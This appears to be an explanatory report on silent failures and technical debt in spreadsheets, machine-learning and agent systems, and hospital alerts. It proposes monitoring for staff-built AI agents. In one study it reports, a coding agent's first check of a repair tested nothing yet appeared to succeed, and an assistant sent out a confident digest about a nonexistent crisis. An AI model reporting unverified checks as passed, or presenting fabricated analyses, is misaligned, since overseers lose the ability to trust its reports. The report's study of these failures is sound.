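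The formula error came to light after the bank had abandoned the model in May. To measure how much certain market rates had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the difference between the old and new rates by their average, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every movement that went through this formula looked half as large as it was. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet showed a rise of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. Smaller movements make a portfolio look safer, and Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) reported that the error lowered VaR.

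This was a silent failure. The spreadsheet produced a figure every day, and the figure was low, as the office had hoped.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million when it adopted the new model. The faulty formula also halved the values it calculated, but the task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, whether it affected every instrument, or by how much it reduced the total. The fall cannot be attributed to the error alone, because the new model also used a different method and would have given a different figure without the mistake.

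The bank lost the $6 billion because the market moved against positions its traders had bought. The spreadsheet's low VaR figure brought the office back under its limit, which let it take on more risk. The subcommittee also found that the office had broken its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, so its managers might have ignored a correct VaR too. In its report, the bank put part of the blame on the spreadsheet, which seems fair, but nobody has shown how much it deserves.

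Unlike the FSA's typical case, the model did not become critical by accident. It was an intentional application under Grossman's scheme, because the office commissioned it for an important purpose, and the bank knew who had built it and reviewed it before use. Yet it ended up in much the same condition as a forgotten spreadsheet on a trader's computer. An inventory entry and a formal approval would not have helped, since the bank already knew about the model and had approved it. The bank needed someone to check a month later whether the copying and pasting had stopped.

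### Did spreadsheets help cause the 2008 crisis?

In 2005 Croll warned that one large, faulty spreadsheet could bring down a financial institution. Four years later, *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse* concluded that spreadsheets had played a role, "perhaps even a significant" one, in the ongoing financial crisis.

The argument centers on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle debts such as mortgages and pay investors according to how many borrowers default. CDOs lost much of their value in the crisis. Bankers valued them in large spreadsheets, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's offered an automated spreadsheet to assess their credit quality. In 2008 the FSA fined the UK operation of Credit Suisse £5.6 million. One of its criticisms was that the CDO business relied too heavily on large spreadsheets, which made it hard to supervise. Croll also believed that spreadsheets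 had let the market grow quickly by making it easy to design and sell products that few people understood.

All of this could be true even if spreadsheets had no effect on the crisis. By Croll's account, nearly every financial firm used them, including those that survived. To show that spreadsheets mattered, a researcher would have to find that firms that relied on them more, or controlled them worse, suffered more than similar firms. The only comparison of that kind in the paper points the other way. Most of the 25 or so departments with spreadsheet-management software were in institutions that became insolvent and needed a government rescue. This gives no support to the idea that better control would have saved them, though it doesn't show that the software did harm either, since the largest banks may have been the most likely both to buy it and to need rescuing.

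The paper's second comparison is no more helpful. Retail banking and the systems that transfer cash between banks ran on traditional software and did not fail, but they did not hold CDOs. They would probably have survived the crisis on spreadsheets too, as long as the calculations were correct.

Croll also conflates faulty spreadsheets with faulty assumptions. A bank that assumes few borrowers will default will overvalue its CDOs if many do, whether it values them in Excel, in professional software or on paper. Croll describes the spreadsheets as having critical flaws in their key assumptions, which is a criticism of the bankers' judgment. The paper does not identify a wrong formula in any CDO spreadsheet, and Croll had read only the published documentation for the Standard & Poor's spreadsheet.

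The claim about speed is more promising. A bank that had to wait a year for its IT department to build a valuation system might have sold fewer CDOs, or noticed their problems before selling them. Croll suggests that under a rule requiring conventional software, the CDO might never have appeared. The paper offers no evidence for the claim, though one could look for it, for instance by comparing how fast products grew at banks that required conventional software and at banks that did not.

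The evidence is better for an earlier and smaller crisis, the collapse of Jamaica's banking system in the late 1990s. *Spreadsheets and the Financial Collapse* summarizes the work of Victoria Lemieux, who studied the banks' records and traced some of the trouble to how staff used spreadsheets and stored files. The banks' main systems could not produce the reports managers needed, so staff used spreadsheets for tasks that included managing cash and deciding on loans. They saved important files on their own hard drives, under names that meant little to anyone else, and deleted them when they liked. Managers and regulators lost track of the banks' true financial positions, which contributed to the crisis. Fraud also contributed, and when forensic auditors came to investigate it, many of the records they needed, often spreadsheets, were missing.

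## Hidden dependencies in machine-learning and agent code

Professional programmers also build things in a hurry and then keep them, and they call the resulting extra work technical debt. Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared releasing the first version of a program to going into debt. The loan is the time a team saves by releasing code before working out the best design. The interest is the extra time later changes take because the code is not quite right, and the team repays the loan by rewriting the code. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if the rewrite came promptly.

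Cunningham's product, a program for managing short-term investments, had grown from a working prototype. Its programmers had rewritten the mature parts many times, and each understood all of it at least roughly. So the metaphor began as a defense of letting a prototype grow into a product, as long as somebody keeps rewriting it. Cunningham also warned that immature code may work fine and completely satisfy the customer, which leaves nobody with an obvious reason to rewrite it.

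Technical debt, unlike a bank loan, comes with no statements or repayment date, and the person who has to fix the problem may not know that anyone took a shortcut. For example, a clerk might save time by letting an invoice agent use a personal login, but somebody else will have to sort that out.

### Google's account of machine-learning debt

A machine-learning system learns its behavior from data, so programmers cannot tell what it will do from its code alone. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes what ten Google engineers learned from running such systems. They argued that the systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain, and that much of this technical debt lies in the connections between systems, which ordinary code checks do not cover. They did not measure how common each problem was, and they wrote years before companies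 used AI agents, but most of the problems apply to agents too.

An undeclared consumer is a person or system that relies on an output without its maintainer knowing. A model's predictions might go into a file or log that other teams can read, and an engineer with a deadline may use them because they are easy to get. Any change to the model can then break the engineer's system, even a change that makes the predictions more accurate. If the predictions have always been 10% too high, the engineer's system may compensate for that, and correcting the model will make its results wrong.

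Undeclared consumers, the users nobody has listed, make it hard to end a trial. A builder can usually throw an experiment away because nobody else will miss it. If it may have undeclared consumers, stopping it is risky, while letting it run for another day has almost no downside. Sculley and colleagues suggested restricting access so that anyone who wants the output has to ask for it.

Changing one input to a model can also change how the model should weigh the others. Suppose a model predicts late payment from a customer's region, age and past orders. If the company starts to record regions differently, the best weights for age and past orders may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, probably have the same weakness, since a sentence added to correct how the model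 reads one supplier's invoices could alter how it reads another's. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and Imani, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public projects and found that a change could introduce logical inconsistencies. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in the notes they saved with the code.

When people can't predict what changing a system will do, they often leave it alone and correct its output elsewhere. For example, if an invoice agent reads one supplier's due dates five days early, a finance analyst might add five days in the payment report. If somebody later fixes the agent, the dates in the report will be five days late. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, where improving any one part makes the whole system worse. An organization may then keep a rough trial version because so many other parts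 depend on its faults.

Glue code carries data into and out of a general-purpose software package. Sculley and colleagues wrote that a mature system might end up as at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue, though they gave no source for the figures. Because the glue fits one package's quirks, trying a different package means rewriting much of the system. A team that picked a package for a trial because it was free and easy to install may therefore still be using it years later.

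Glue code that prepares data grows into a pipeline jungle. Whenever somebody finds a useful new source, they add a step that downloads it, merges it with other data or saves an intermediate file. Eventually nobody knows which steps still matter, and testing often means running the whole sequence. The Google paper's remedy is to redesign the pipeline from scratch, which is hard to justify while the old one still works.

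Programmers often try out an idea by adding a branch to the code already in use, with a switch that selects the new method or the old one. A single branch is easy to add, but ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, too many for most teams to test. Abandoned branches stay in the product after people have forgotten what they were for, because deleting them brings no visible benefit and might break something. Leaving them can be worse, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

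Sculley and colleagues also list a "prototype smell" (programmers call a sign of possible trouble a "smell"). If a team keeps returning to its prototyping tools, its main system may be too hard to change. When time is short, the team may be tempted to use the prototype for real work.

### Renaming a column

In November, the clerk's successor in accounts finds the invoice agent's instructions and tidies them up, shortening "due date" to "date" because the table is too wide for the screen. The agent starts a new column called "date" and leaves the old one blank for every new invoice. The successor doesn't know about the three systems that now read the table: the finance analyst's payment report, a script the treasury department uses to forecast the company's cash needs, and an agent purchasing built to answer suppliers' emails.

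The treasury script requires a due date in every row, so it stops at the first blank and shows an error message. Someone in treasury sees it the same morning and asks around until they find the successor.

The payment report keeps running, but the analyst wrote its formulas to skip any invoice that has no due date yet, so on Friday it lists the older invoices and leaves out the new ones. The week looks quiet, and finance learns of the problem only when a supplier complains about a late payment.

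Purchasing's agent has no fixed rule about columns. It takes "date" to mean the invoice date when it is actually the due date, adds the company's usual 30 days, and tells suppliers to expect their money a month after it is due. The ability to interpret an unfamiliar table is normally an advantage, but here it produces a wrong date instead of a missing one.

After the call from treasury, the successor changes the name back. The invoices from the days in between still have no due date, so the company pays them late. The successor now knows that the table has at least one hidden reader, and may decide never to edit the instructions again. If people had needed permission to read the table, the successor could have emailed three colleagues before making the change.

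### Counting the debt that developers admit

Researchers who study public code can search for comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". They call these shortcuts self-admitted technical debt. They cannot see private files, such as a spreadsheet in a company's finance department.

*PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) started with 93,142 Python files from 37,944 public GitHub repositories that used language-model services or related tools. The data dated from January 2024. Removing duplicates and irrelevant text left 340,840 comments. A trained classifier and a keyword search flagged 6,042 of these (1.8%) as admitted debt, and two people sorted a sample of 998.

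Prompt debt was the most common kind specific to language models, with 66 comments. Another 45 comments concerned settings such as how random the output should be, 43 concerned software frameworks, 21 concerned cost, and 6 concerned training or examples. Together, these five kinds make up only 18% of the sample. In some of the prompt comments, programmers postponed the kind of decision that caused trouble in the invoice table. One read "Turn response to JSON" (JSON is a standard format with named fields), which suggests that the programmer had not yet settled the output format. Aljohani and Do did not measure how long the debts lasted.

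*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 other machine-learning projects and 159 ordinary software projects. It used each project's version history to trace when developers added and removed comments admitting technical debt.

| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Ordinary software |
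|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments admitting debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median life of an admitted debt | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share of admitted debts removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

A median life of a year and a half is long for something marked as temporary. But the researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from language-model projects and found that 44% were not debt at all. If that rate holds for all the flagged comments in those projects, the true share is closer to 2.2%. The lifetime figures have the same weakness, because the detector flagged 91,046 comments over the projects' histories, too many to check by hand.

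The paper reports that developers of language-model projects removed only 4.2% of the debts that were the first in their file. This needs checking, because the paper's figures for ordinary software are inconsistent. It counts 14,805 debts in 10,359 files of ordinary software, so at most 4,446 were not the first in their file, but its removal rates imply that developers removed about 7,800 of these later debts. Perhaps the researchers counted debts differently for different tables, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the 4.2% is weak evidence that early shortcuts are permanent.

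Selvanayagam and colleagues classified the debts in the 143 sampled comments that were clear enough to sort. Three new kinds made up 22.4% of these. In 11.2% of the comments, developers were waiting for an update to outside software, as in "Remove once accelerate is updated" (accelerate is a programming library). In another 6.3%, they were working around faults or missing features in the software that runs models, and in 4.9% they had put off making code run faster on particular hardware. The paper gives conflicting figures for the older categories, with design debt most common in one passage and requirements debt in another. The first of the new kinds shows one way temporary code stays in place. The developer has written down when to remove it, but somebody has to notice that another organization has released the update.

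There is less evidence about agents. In *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks*, Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) wrote that no study had yet examined admitted debt in agent systems. They planned to search for it in five frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and published the plan before they had results. Their results will cover the toolkits' code, not what companies build with them. In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) took 31 kinds of debt known from earlier AI systems, including glue code, and worked out what each might look like in agents. Because they reasoned from earlier research, their list is useful for deciding what to look for but does not show how often any of it happens.

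### What the counts miss

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) objects to the whole method, arguing that most prompt debt is silent because nobody can tell that a prompt has got worse if nobody has specified or tested what it should do. Developers cannot admit to debt they don't see. This applies especially to undeclared consumers, which by definition the person writing the comments doesn't know about. It also applies to the clerk, who wrote instructions in plain English and never thought of them as code. The detectors also flag many harmless comments, so the published percentages could overstate how often developers admit to debt while far understating how much debt exists.

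Public projects may also differ from company systems. In the sample that Selvanayagam and colleagues used, 101 of the 159 language-model projects were infrastructure or tools for other programmers, and the other 58 were applications for end users. Strangers can read public code and offer fixes, while perhaps one person ever looks at the invoice agent's instructions. But some companies have strict reviews and paid maintainers, which many public projects lack. Nobody has compared the two well enough to say which has more debt.

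Taking on technical debt can also be sensible. Sculley and colleagues agreed with Cunningham that "not all debt is bad", and the article *Managing Technical Debt* makes the same point. For trials, part of the argument is that it can save time. Suppose a department runs 20 trials, building each one properly would take three extra days, and cleaning up a successful one later would take ten. Building all 20 properly would add 60 days. If only one survives, cleaning it up adds ten, and waiting takes less time unless six or more survive. But the saving depends on somebody noticing which trials have survived and cleaning them up. Hidden users make survival harder to notice, which weakens the case for taking on the debt.

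### Whether coding agents make repayment cheaper

Waiting to clean up code becomes even more attractive if AI agents can do the work. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives an encouraging example from OpenAI, where a small team built an internal product of about a million lines with Codex, the company's coding agent, without writing any of the code themselves. Codex copied patterns from the existing code, including bad ones, and the team was soon spending every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The engineers then wrote down their rules for good code and set agents to search regularly for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

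OpenAI sells Codex, and the product was only five months old. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such a system stays coherent over years. Still, a series of short reviews replaced work that had taken a day each week, which saved a lot of time if the repairs were sound.

Evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used automatic checks to compare code before and after each of about 302,600 commits (saved changes) that five AI coding assistants had helped write in 6,299 projects. The assistants removed 439,817 code smells, such as unused variables, and added 432,748, so they left the code very slightly tidier. But they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, and more errors that could make a program fail.

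About 23% of the issues the assistants introduced remained in the latest version of the code. The study did not run the same checks on changes that people wrote alone, so its results can't be used to compare the assistants with programmers. Its data end in March 2026, and newer models may do better. An earlier study, *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), found that 26.1% of agents' commits in public Java projects explicitly aimed to reorganize existing code. The improvements were small, and the agents did not consistently reduce the number of known design problems.

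Agents can also let technical debt persist by working around it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examined outdated lines from three real projects' instruction files, which coding agents read at the start of every session. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Two models worked on bug fixes with each line left outdated, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs.

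The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two extra steps per run with the outdated test command, a third more than with the correct one. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the repair tested nothing, and the agent's usual way of shortening the output made the command appear to succeed. The other two lines caused no measurable extra work. No agent corrected an instruction file, although the outdated command needed only a one-line edit.

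The experiment was small, and the researchers asked the agents only to fix bugs, so leaving the file alone may have been right. But a programmer who runs into the same wrong command every morning will probably get annoyed and correct it. An agent starts each session fresh and works around the error again, and the project's maintainers see only a successful repair. Lopopolo's team dealt with this by giving one agent the job of finding outdated documents and proposing corrections.

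People may also stop understanding the code they are responsible for. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that developers accept before they can explain or safely change it. Some developers in the study handed bugs back to an AI system and relied on tests to confirm the fix. The study concludes that this bypassed the debt and made them more dependent on AI. In Cunningham's team, by contrast, rewriting the code was also how the programmers came to understand it.

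Coding agents have probably made it easier to repair faults that automatic checks can find. They help much less with dependencies outside the code. Lopopolo writes that anything an agent cannot access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it. The payment report is a spreadsheet in another department, so a coding agent could rewrite the whole invoice agent in an afternoon and break the report again, unless somebody gives it a record of who reads the table.

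## Hospital alerts that stopped working unnoticed

In November 2009, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston changed the number for a heart drug in its patient records. An alert that looked for the old number began to miss patients, and nobody noticed for more than three years. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this fault and three others in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The alerts were fixed rules that people had written, such as "if the patient takes this drug and has not had that test, suggest the test", and they used no language model. The hospital had built them deliberately, not as trials, and it employed people to maintain them and kept a log of changes.

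### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone treats an irregular heartbeat, but it can make the thyroid underactive or, less often, overactive. The hospital therefore wanted every patient on the drug to have a yearly thyroid test. The alert suggested ordering one if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

The rule identified amiodarone by the internal code 40. When the code changed to 7099, nobody updated the rule. The rule was in effect an undeclared consumer of the code, like the payment report that read the invoice agent's table.

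Patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. A patient who started in January 2010 had the new code, but the alert was not due for that patient until January 2011, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts slowly fell as some patients with the old code came off the drug and others started it with the new one. Wright and colleagues estimated that a working rule would have produced 33,293 alerts over the whole period. The faulty rule produced 23,519, about 29% fewer. A doctor could still see the alert regularly and have no reason to suspect that it was missing for other patients.

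The hospital found the fault by luck in February 2013, when Wright was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of several products and chose this alert as an example. The test patients had been on amiodarone for more than a year without a thyroid test, but no alert appeared. The hospital corrected the rule the next day.

Nobody had reported the problem because a chart with a missing alert looks the same as the chart of a patient who needs none. A doctor who sees no alert may reasonably assume that the thyroid test is up to date. This kind of silent failure is particularly hard to detect because the doctors best placed to notice it would have to know already that the test was overdue, and a doctor who knew that would probably just order it.

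### Three more faults

After the demonstration, the team graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared over time. One graph immediately looked wrong. An alert that suggested lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011, while similar alerts for other ages continued. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children.

The staff's log listed no change to the rule since 2006, and a software fault had corrupted the automatic log. The team eventually had old backup tapes restored and compared versions of the rule from before and after it stopped working. Someone had added two conditions, on the child's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The software treated an empty condition as false, so the rule could never apply. Wright and colleagues suspect that an employee had meant to edit a different rule. Someone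 later removed the conditions, also without recording the change, so the rule was already working again when the researchers discovered the fault.

The third fault was much easier to see. A software upgrade included a small cleanup of the reminder code that nobody expected to change how reminders worked, but alerts multiplied across the whole system. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed alerts suggesting mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test, and many users complained at once.

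The fourth involved an alert that suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The alert relied on a separate classification service to identify which drugs counted. After a server restart, a database problem caused that service to return an empty list, so the alert appeared for patients already on aspirin. Users reported this almost immediately too, but the hospital took weeks to find the cause.

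| Alert | Estimated effect | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests with amiodarone | 9,774 missing | Over three years | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead tests at age two | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers, from a graph, after it had ended |
| All alerts, after an upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users, at once |
| Aspirin and similar drugs | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users, almost at once |

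These numbers are higher than the number of patients the faults affected, because the same alert can appear several times during one visit. Wright and colleagues did not count how many children or heart patients missed a test, and some doctors would have ordered one without the alert.

### The survey

To see whether other hospitals had similar malfunctions, the researchers emailed a survey to a mailing list for chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. The most common causes were upgrades to the record system and changes to codes or data fields, with 18 mentions each.

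Twenty-four of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing and six through reports on how the alerts performed. Eighteen had little or no confidence that they could catch every malfunction before it reached users.

The sample was small, and officers who had struggled with faulty alerts may have been more likely to answer. But they could report only the faults that somebody had found. Most relied on users to report faults, and users mainly complain about alerts they can see, so the survey probably missed many alerts that had stopped firing. Complaints also did not always reach the right people. At the Brigham, users often knew about a malfunction when the developers and the staff responsible for patient safety did not.

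### Counting alerts

Counting alerts across the hospital can show that one is missing, which a single doctor cannot see. Wright and colleagues used the days when an alert was working to estimate how many alerts to expect on a given date, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends. They then compared this estimate with the actual number during the fault.

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tried to count faulty alerts at a hospital in Oregon that used Epic, a widely sold record system. One of them inspected five years of graphs for 226 alerts and picked out 21 that looked odd. Four were faults that neither staff nor users had noticed before. Eight had innocent explanations, and the researchers could not explain the other nine, partly because the system overwrote the old version of a rule whenever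 someone edited it.

One of the four faults came from inaction. An analyst was responsible for switching off the reminder to give patients a flu vaccine before they went home each year, and for switching it back on for the next flu season. In two seasons the analyst was on leave with no substitute, and nobody else remembered to switch it back on.

Kassakian and colleagues also tested an automatic method, the control chart, which plots a count against its own average and flags unusual values. Such counts typically vary at random by about the square root of their average, so an alert that appears 100 times a month would usually vary by about 10. The chart would flag any month below 70 or above 130. If a fault removed 15% of the alerts, the count would fall to about 85, and the chart would not flag it. A second test can detect these smaller changes, but only after eight months in a row on the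 same side of the average.

The method suited only 154 of the 226 alerts. The others, including the flu reminder, lacked a steady enough history. Among the suitable alerts, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 that had looked odd to the human reviewer, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 that had looked normal, so their precision was 29%. But both figures measure agreement with a person looking at graphs. The researchers confirmed only three of the 62 flagged alerts as faults. They did not investigate the 44 that had looked normal, so some of those may have been faults too, but a hospital that followed up every flag would do a lot of work for each fault it found.

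The number of alerts can change even when nothing is broken. One of the false alarms concerned an alert about a shortage of the anesthetic propofol, which presumably fired more or less often as the shortage changed. Counting alerts also cannot reveal a rule that has been wrong since its first day, because the earlier counts reflect the same mistake. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar faults across organizations and record systems, and listed the difficulty of designing an alert correctly among the causes.

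Different statistical methods catch different faults. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (2018), Ray, McEvoy and colleagues tested six methods on alerts with known faults. Five detected the lead alert's sudden stop, and the sixth detected the amiodarone alert's slow decline. A hospital that tests methods only on sudden failures might therefore choose one that misses gradual failures.

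Testing could prevent some faults from reaching users. Wright and colleagues recommended testing alerts in the live system after major upgrades and changes to rules, including alerts that nobody meant to change. Kassakian and colleagues thought there were too many changes elsewhere in the record system to test the alerts after each one. Few people would think to test a medical alert after some of these changes. In one case, the hospital closed a "department" that existed mainly for billing and scheduling, which caused a fault in an alert that checked cancer patients' height because the alert depended on that department.

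### Whether hospitals monitor their AI tools

Many hospitals now also use predictive AI to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of deteriorating. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2024 national survey. Among US hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% had done so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

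This is better than the Brigham's experience might suggest, but a hospital that checked a model once after launch could give the same answer as one that checks it every day. About half of the hospitals responded. Three-quarters of those using predictive AI said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating it, which may mean that review is thorough or that each group leaves the job to another. The quality leader in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* suspects that most organizations have not clearly assigned responsibility for continuing to monitor AI.

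According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most of the AI that radiologists use lacks robust performance monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health-care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. That figure describes the products' plans, so it does not contradict what hospitals say about their own checks.

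Stanford Health Care has gone further than most hospitals in monitoring its AI tools. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe its plans for individual tools, which specify what to measure, when to review it, who must respond if it changes, and how. Staff check whether a tool is running and whether changes to other software, like the one that broke the amiodarone alert, have affected it. They also check whether its output is still accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too expensive for hospitals with few resources.

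Generative AI writes text, such as notes of a patient's visit. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Their figures cover adoption but not monitoring. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement cautions that standard measures do not fully apply to these tools.

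### Counting an agent's output

Counting an AI agent's outputs would catch some of its failures. A daily count of new due dates would have exposed the renamed column in the invoice table within a day. The company could also compare the number of invoices in the mailbox with the number of complete rows in the table. This would work better than comparing the row count with an average of past weeks, because a quiet week would lower both the invoice count and the row count.

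But neither count would show that an agent had filled the due-date column with invoice dates. Doctors complained when the Brigham's rules suggested a mammogram for a baby boy because the advice was absurd, but a language model's mistakes are often less obvious.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a faulty character made a request to a language model fail, and the error messages ended up in a file of notes for the next model to summarize. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. A count of digests would have shown nothing unusual. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible".

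Other failures in the same system more closely resembled the missing alerts. One daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule, and for 13 hours the assistant returned nothing in response to any message. Comparing the amount of output with the amount expected could have caught both failures.

People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output, even though the system had 4,286 automatic tests. That share is high partly because Wu left out problems that the tests caught before they did harm. The study also covers only one system, and the system's owner conducted it with help from an AI model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found a similar pattern in a broader set of 36 publicly documented AI incidents. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert had gone off, and people learned of the problem through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Neither study includes failures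 that nobody has discovered.

The demonstration that exposed the amiodarone fault suggests another check. A company could give its invoice agent a made-up invoice every morning and compare the result with the known due date. A correct result is weaker evidence for an agent than for a fixed rule, because the agent may still misread an invoice with a different layout. Somebody therefore also needs to compare a few real rows with the original invoices, which takes a minute per invoice and which the clerk used to do every day. A prediction about a patient may be impossible to check at the time, because the correct answer often arrives late or never, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out.

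## AI agents built by staff without engineers

Levy and Berger report that staff in the legal department of a major aerospace company built an AI agent that came to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew. They add that the department had no way to tell what had changed, which connected service had broken, or whose job it was to fix it.

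The account is only one paragraph long. It omits the company's name, what the agent did, when staff built it, whether they meant it as a trial, how many people relied on it, whether the IT department had approved it, and what the department did next. A reader cannot tell whether the agent was a critical dependency or just a convenience with access to confidential files.

Levy and Berger nevertheless write that the same pattern is repeating in logistics, human resources, procurement and finance departments worldwide, and that industry is accumulating "business-critical agents that no one is watching". They describe no second case and give no count of such agents. The rest of their paper covers what can go wrong with these agents and how an organization might check them.

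### Nine kinds of failure

Levy and Berger sort the failures of long-lived agents into nine classes and suggest a check for each. The middle column below applies each class to the invoice agent, assuming it can now search a folder of supplier contracts.

| Failure class | What could happen to the invoice agent | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependency | The supplier replaces the model, and the new one reads dates differently | Confirm that the model is available and test the effect of changes to it |
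| Tool invocation | The connection to the shared table returns an error | Call each tool and inspect the result |
| Retrieval | The agent searches last year's contracts | Run typical searches and compare the results with the expected material |
| Permission and credential | The company withdraws the clerk's login | Confirm that every login and permission still works |
| Output contract | The due-date column is blank | Check for the required fields and format |
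| Workflow and scheduling | The six o'clock run does not start | Check when the agent last ran successfully |
| Semantic degradation | The due dates look plausible but are wrong | Run typical examples and compare the answers with what the task requires |
| Ownership | The clerk moves to the sales department | Confirm that there is a current owner and somebody to alert |
| Governance | Nobody has recorded that payments depend on the table | Check the agent's inventory entry, importance, version history and retirement rules |

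Most of the classes come from research on how professional teams run software. Levy and Berger added ownership and governance because of what they saw in the legal department. They do not claim the list is complete, and they did not count how often each failure occurs.

One event can cause several of these failures. When the clerk changes jobs in October, the agent loses its owner and perhaps its login. The lost login is much easier to notice because the agent stops. Levy and Berger consider the hardest failures to be those where the agent keeps producing output, because they are silent, like the missing hospital alerts. They also note that the people who build and use these agents often cannot see the logs or permission histories that an engineer would check first.

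### The readiness contract

Levy and Berger propose giving each agent a "readiness contract", a short list of observable conditions that must hold before anyone treats the agent as ready for use. Their example is an agent that an employee builds to extract information from controlled technical documents. Its contract has five conditions:

1. The agent can reach its source documents and the index it uses to search them.
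2. Typical searches return current and relevant material.
3. The tools it needs run and return the expected fields.
4. Its output has the required structure and every mandatory field.
5. It has a valid owner and a route for reporting problems.

If the company issues a new edition of a maintenance manual but the index still contains the old one, an ordinary check for errors finds nothing, because the agent can reach the index, its tools work, and it fills in every field. Only the second condition fails. An agent that fails a condition may still answer some questions correctly, and meeting all five does not guarantee correct answers.

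Software run by the organization would write these checks for the employee. When registering the agent, the employee would describe its task, its importance and the things it depends on, and give a few examples of good results. The software would turn this into a contract and test the agent against it on a schedule, or after a change such as a model update. If an unimportant agent failed a test, the software might only tell the owner. If the agent did regular operational work, the software would also alert an administrator and might block the agent until someone repaired it. If the invoice agent were blocked, somebody in accounts would have to know how to enter due dates by hand.

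In the legal department, a contract like this would have immediately settled who should get the alert. Detecting a fault would have been harder, because lawyers can disagree about what makes a good answer, and someone would have had to write examples clear enough to test against.

The proposal also depends on what the builder knows and is willing to report. Levy and Berger want each agent's record to list the people and systems that use its output. The clerk could not have listed the finance analyst, because the analyst never mentioned linking the payment report to the table. A clerk who considers the agent a one-month test also has little reason to register it.

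### Six scenarios

Levy and Berger built a prototype "auditor" to test whether software could apply their scheme. It is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone sets up mainly by writing instructions. A user gives it a description of an agent and any evidence, such as a record of a recent run. The auditor lists what the agent depends on, drafts a contract, and reports problems with suggested repairs. It has to separate confirmed findings from risks and from things it cannot determine.

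The auditor was tested on six scenarios. In four, the evidence contained a definite fault: a missing source document, a missing output field, an error message from a tool, and an agent with no owner. In the other two, the correct answer was that the auditor could not tell, because it could not verify how current a source was or inspect an agent's private settings. Its conclusions matched the expected ones in all six.

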